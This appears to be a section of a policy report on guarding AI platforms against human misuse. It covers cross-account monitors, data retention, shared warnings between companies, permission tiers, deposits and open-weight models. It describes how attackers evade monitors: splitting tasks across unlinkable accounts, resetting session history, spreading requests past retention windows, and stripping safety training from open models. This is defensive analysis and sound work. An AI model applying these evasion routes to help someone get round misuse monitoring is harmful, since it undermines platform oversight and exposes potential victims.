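*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works across accounts. An ordinary filter first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model checks them together to see whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic never reaches this slower step, so most users notice almost no delay.

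The researchers hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations and compared their monitor with one that read each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.5% |
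| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and harmless conversations probably outnumber attacks by far more than 100 to one on a real platform. Refusing 1.5% of a million harmless conversations would disrupt 15,000 of them.

Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found weaknesses, which helped the researchers improve it. The monitor also caught people trying to get a model to bypass its safeguards, because they reused variants of the same trick across accounts.

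Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They consider an attacker who uses accounts the platform can't link and sends requests that honest users also make. The same 100 requests could come from 100 students or from one operator who combines the answers elsewhere, and the platform couldn't tell which from anything it sees. Analyzing the requests more closely can't help, because they don't show who receives the answers.

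Suppose that 5% of honest requests in a sensitive field ask for a part that the attacker also needs, and the platform is willing to refuse 1% of honest requests. If it spends all of those refusals on this part, it can refuse one request in five for it, which stops 20% of attackers who try once. Attackers who try five times are harder to stop, because the platform has to refuse the same request five times in a row, and has to do the same to honest users who ask again. For small refusal rates, the greatest share of attacks it can stop is roughly:

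share stopped = refusal budget ÷ (share of honest requests × number of tries)

With five tries, this falls from 20% to 4%.

Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring methods on 91 tasks and more than 11,000 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. None reliably stopped the attacks while refusing at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated requests. A monitor that treated all users as one person stopped every attack but refused 22% of the harmless requests for the same kinds of help. A monitor given a list of the accounts that shared answers would have stopped every attack without refusing anyone else.

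The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Brown and colleagues' attackers left similar traces on several accounts, while Sun and colleagues assumed that honest users leave the same traces. Their traffic was artificial, so the failure rates don't apply directly to a real platform. But both studies support looking for links outside the requests' text, such as the shared payment methods and coordinated timing that exposed the distillation campaigns. *TwinGate* (2026), which presents a monitor for traffic that platforms can't trace to users, notes that an attacker can reset a session's history by opening another session.

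Honest users can make linking easier by keeping the same account. A platform can then be more suspicious of sensitive requests from new accounts. This helps against an operator who opens accounts as needed, but not against one who opened them a year ago.

### Keeping the evidence

A platform can compare new requests with earlier ones only if someone has stored the earlier ones. Anthropic therefore required customers of Fable 5 to let it store their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the worst misuse may involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, and that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring for unusual behaviour.

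Many businesses objected to the retention rule because they handle medical records, legal documents or unpublished financial results. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. In September 2026, less than three months after introducing the rule, Anthropic announced a replacement that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Until the replacement was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without any data retention.

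OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier. In both systems, software looks for patterns across related interactions without the AI company's employees reading them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that OpenAI receives the type and severity of the suspected activity and can act on it. The customer can investigate using its own copy of the data and share some of it to appeal. Anthropic instead sends its flags to the customer, whose staff review them.

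Anthropic's arrangement suits an honest bank with a stolen password or a hijacked agent, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. It is much weaker against a dishonest customer, who would be warned that the monitor had noticed something. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens in that case. For a tier that unlocks exploits, the platform should receive at least the limited signal that OpenAI describes. Anthropic already requires applicants to its cybersecurity tiers to keep their data available for monitoring.

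These systems are a good but partial answer to the objection that monitoring destroys privacy. A company must still trust the software that reads its data, and small customers may not be able to run their own storage. OpenAI requires customers who want zero retention with Private Safety Processing to set up storage they control and meet further technical conditions.

A patient client can also evade a 30-day window by spreading its requests over a longer period. Keeping every request for a year would catch more misuse but expose far more private material. The platform could instead keep only each client's 30 most suspicious requests for a year, using a memory like Brown and colleagues', and delete the rest after a month.

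### Sharing warnings between companies

A client banned by one AI company can usually try another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up an agreement in March 2025 that lets companies warn one another. According to its *Progress Update*, members have shared ways to bypass safeguards, information about possible attackers and their methods, and findings about dangerous capabilities. The Forum manages the exchange to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

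Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese companies copying their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, from hacking and fraud to biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It says that Anthropic passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

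Shared warnings help after a client's first misuse, because a company can learn that a client with a clean record on its own platform has attacked another company. They also make an account more expensive to replace if the operator has to change its payment cards and internet addresses on every platform. They don't reveal a client who has behaved well everywhere.

However, coverage is limited to the Forum's six members, which Meserole (2026), its executive director, lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies, but meanwhile an operator can move to a company outside the group.

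Wrongful bans would spread too. Suppose each of the six companies wrongly bans one honest client in 1,000, and all of them automatically copy each other's bans. If the mistakes are independent, about six honest clients in 1,000 would lose access everywhere. A company should therefore treat another's warning as a reason to look more closely at the client, and make its own decision.

### Permission by purpose

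A platform can also limit the damage from a mistaken approval by making each approval cover less. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes dividing sensitive knowledge into categories and requiring different evidence for each. In its biology example, basic knowledge is open to anyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier identifies the category of each answer, and the platform then checks whether the user has permission to see it.

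A record built to deceive is worth less under this system because it doesn't carry over to other fields. Someone approved for virology doesn't get help with exploits, and a long history of harmless spreadsheet questions doesn't unlock help with either. The system also makes it harder to get around the limits by splitting up a task, since the parts may need permission too. It doesn't stop a qualified virologist from misusing virology.

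Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. An identity check would cost the platform less than $2 per user. But nobody has tested the whole system, and saying it "will solve" the problem is too confident. Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that honest researchers need. Researchers in some countries can't get the certificates, so Wybitul suggests that staff approve these researchers individually for now.

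The category of a request is easier to check than its purpose. A classifier can recognise that a question is about viruses, but not whether the answer will be used to develop a vaccine. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email from September, addresses purpose by limiting the client to the uses described in its application. Anthropic can narrow or revoke the permission if the client's activity falls outside those uses, so a monitor can compare the client's behaviour with the description. For example, a firm approved to test its own website would have to explain why its agent was studying a bank's payment system.

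### Giving defenders a head start

Differential access means deciding who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders benefit before attackers do. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the US government should help more defenders, including federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators, get such access. They cite a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities double every four months, and estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. At that pace, even a seven-month lead amounts to fewer than two doublings.

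The platform or government can choose these defenders by what they protect, without waiting for them to build a record. A hundred well-behaved accounts then lose most of their value to an attacker. But some patient attackers could still qualify. Anthropic's Project Glasswing includes maintainers of critical software, and the attacker Jia Tan also maintained such software in early 2024.

Access also helps defenders only if they can use it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and that hospitals and utilities can't easily shut down their systems to install every fix. Finding flaws faster could even leave them worse off if attackers exploit the flaws before they are fixed. A shortlist of powerful users is also an attractive target for thieves. Defenders with early access therefore need money and staff for repairs, as well as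 the same monitoring as other clients.

### Limits on harm

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* shows how much easier it is for a platform to catch misuse when harm takes many requests. Suppose someone needs 100 answers to make a biological weapon, and the monitor has a 5% chance of catching each request. The chance of catching that person before they finish is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). It would fall to 40% if ten answers were enough, and to 5% if one were enough.

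The calculation assumes that a ban stops the person from using any other account. If the same 100 requests came from 100 unlinked accounts, the platform would expect to close five and leave 95 open. Redwood Research therefore pairs the monitoring with identity checks and referral to the police. It also suggests a higher price for the biology model and perhaps a fixed monthly fee per user.

Limits work differently for hacking, where damage can build up over many attacks. Redwood Research suggests that keeping criminal requests below 100,000 might be enough to keep damage under $100 million, or $1,000 per request on average. At that average, a platform can tolerate failing to catch some criminal requests. But a rare request could do far more damage by producing a way into thousands of hospitals, so a monthly limit on exploits is useful mainly against ordinary crime.

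A limit still works if the client's record is dishonest, as long as a good record can't raise the limit without review. It should apply to the principal across all accounts and agents, or the operator can multiply it by adding more of them.

For the most harmful requests, the limit can be zero. Anthropic blocks some uses in every tier, such as ransomware, because they help attackers far more than defenders, so even a perfectly forged application doesn't get access to them. The blocks also deny some defenders legitimate methods. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, including ways of avoiding detection.

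These refusals still depend on the quality of the classifiers and training behind them. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A platform should therefore keep monitoring the requests it intends to refuse.

### Taking access away

Revoking access limits how long a mistaken approval lasts, whether or not the record was honest, but it only takes effect once the platform acts. At OpenAI's highest standard rate, a client could send 900,000 requests in an hour, so a human decision the next morning may come too late. Redwood Research suggests automatically pausing users when the monitor has referred many of their requests, then having people decide whether to ban them. An honest client would then lose access for a while rather than be banned.

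The platform often has to act without knowing the client's intent. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the researchers got around geographic restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their work. Anthropic didn't know whether they wanted to make a weapon. Ending their access was reasonable because they combined dangerous biology with a hidden purpose and a concealed location, though concealing a location can have an innocent explanation.

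Revoking access can't take back an exploit or a protocol the client has already received. It also does little to deter an operator who has another account ready.

### Refundable deposits

A deposit makes the client risk money that it gets back if it behaves. Ordinary prepaid credit doesn't do this, because an attacker can spend the credit before anyone notices the misuse. If the platform keeps a deposit of D when it catches misuse, the earlier condition, leaving out legal risk, becomes:

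G > p × (D + min(R, V))

Suppose an operator can gain $10,000 from one act of misuse, the platform catches a quarter of such acts, and losing the account costs the operator $600. Without a deposit, the expected loss is $150. To make the misuse unprofitable, the deposit must be at least $10,000 ÷ 0.25 − $600, or $39,400.

| Gain from misuse | 50% chance of being caught | 25% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
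| $1,000 | $1,400 | $3,400 | $99,400 |
| $10,000 | $19,400 | $39,400 | $999,400 |
| $1 million | About $2 million | About $4 million | About $100 million |

The deposit doesn't depend on the record, so a year of deceptive good behaviour doesn't reduce it. The total deposit also grows with the number of accounts, unlike a waiting period. A $500 deposit on each of the 24,000 accounts in the first distillation campaigns would have tied up $12 million. But if the operator got it all back after six weeks, the cost at 8% annual interest would have been only about $110,000. The platform has to detect misuse before it returns the money, so it should hold the deposit for some months after access ends.

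Deposits fail when misuse is hard to detect. A provider may never learn that someone broke into a company using an exploit its model wrote. If the provider catches only 1% of misuse, it needs a deposit of nearly $1 million to deter someone who would gain $10,000.

Deposits also fail when the harm is very large, because the calculation is based on the attacker's gain, not the victims' losses. An attacker who earns $10,000 might do $5 million of damage to a hospital, and a $39,400 deposit would cover less than 1% of it. Someone who wants to kill people may not be deterred by any sum. Deposits also become impractical when an attacker places a high value on access. If an intelligence agency values an intrusion at $10 million, the platform would need a deposit of about $40 million, which would exclude nearly every honest security firm.

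A deposit also does not deter a thief or a hijacked agent, because the money at risk belongs to the victim. Deposits therefore work best for volume tiers and against small frauds, where the gains are modest and the platform can see most of the misuse.

### What honest clients pay

A $39,400 deposit would cost an honest firm about $3,150 a year at 8% interest. If the platform wrongly kept one deposit in 100 each year, honest firms would lose another $394 a year on average. A large company would hardly notice these costs, but a new one might not have the money for the deposit. An insurer, a university or an established customer could guarantee the deposit, which would also give someone outside the platform a reason to check the newcomer. The guarantor would probably charge for this, and some honest people would still find no one willing to back them.

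The platform shouldn't profit from its own mistakes. It could let an independent arbitrator decide disputed cases, and it could give forfeited deposits to victims or a charity.

False positives also slow down honest clients. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate activity. Helton, a security practitioner, ran into Anthropic's new safeguards in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It calls this range of requests a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

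Approval through an access tier partly addresses this by letting a verified defender do work that the margin would block. The platform can also respond less severely when it is unsure, by sending a request to a weaker model or asking for an explanation. In an example from Redwood Research, people audit the most suspicious 0.1% of requests to a biology model. An honest biologist who sent 1,000 typical requests would still have a 63% chance of having at least one read. That seems acceptable if reading a request doesn't automatically lead to a penalty.

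### The power to refuse

Every measure that makes access easier to withdraw also gives more power to whoever withdraws it. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, which shows how broadly governments can use that power. Newsday reported that when the restrictions ended, Fable 5 became widely available, but Mythos 5 returned only to selected American organisations that the federal government had approved.

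Some early users of a preview version kept their access throughout. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* attributes the difference to the wording of the export rule rather than the users' merit. A foreign hospital with an excellent security record could have done nothing to keep its access to Fable 5.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers to define the tiers. This would reduce a company's power to favour its own partners, but the June order came from a government, so public control has risks too. Published criteria, written reasons for refusals and an appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision would protect clients better. A platform may have to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it can still share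 them with the appeal body.

### Open-weight models

An attacker can avoid every tier by using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work. Anyone with suitable computers can run their own copy without an account. As Toh and Jain explain, the developer can no longer monitor that copy, slow it down, revoke access or install better safeguards. They cite research in which people removed the safety training from one large model for less than $200.

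Open models also weaken access tiers for closed models. In both of Brown and colleagues' studies, the attackers used a weaker open model to plan the task and asked a stronger model only for the individual parts. With a better open model, attackers would need less help from the stronger one and could disguise their requests better.

Toh and Jain would keep open release of weights for less capable systems and exclude only those near the frontier. Publishing weights lets people work privately, adapt models to neglected languages and check researchers' results, and it reduces everyone's dependence on a few companies. Excluding frontier systems would need agreement between countries, because a single developer who publishes a comparable model makes the others' restrictions much less useful.

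Until then, access tiers mainly give defenders time. If an open model catches up in six months, an attacker has little reason to spend two years earning access to the closed one, and defenders have about six months to fix what the closed one can find. Once the restricted ability is freely available, tiers do little good, but honest clients still bear the burden of them. With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. A platform that follows this rule has to test open models regularly and loosen its own restrictions as those models improve.
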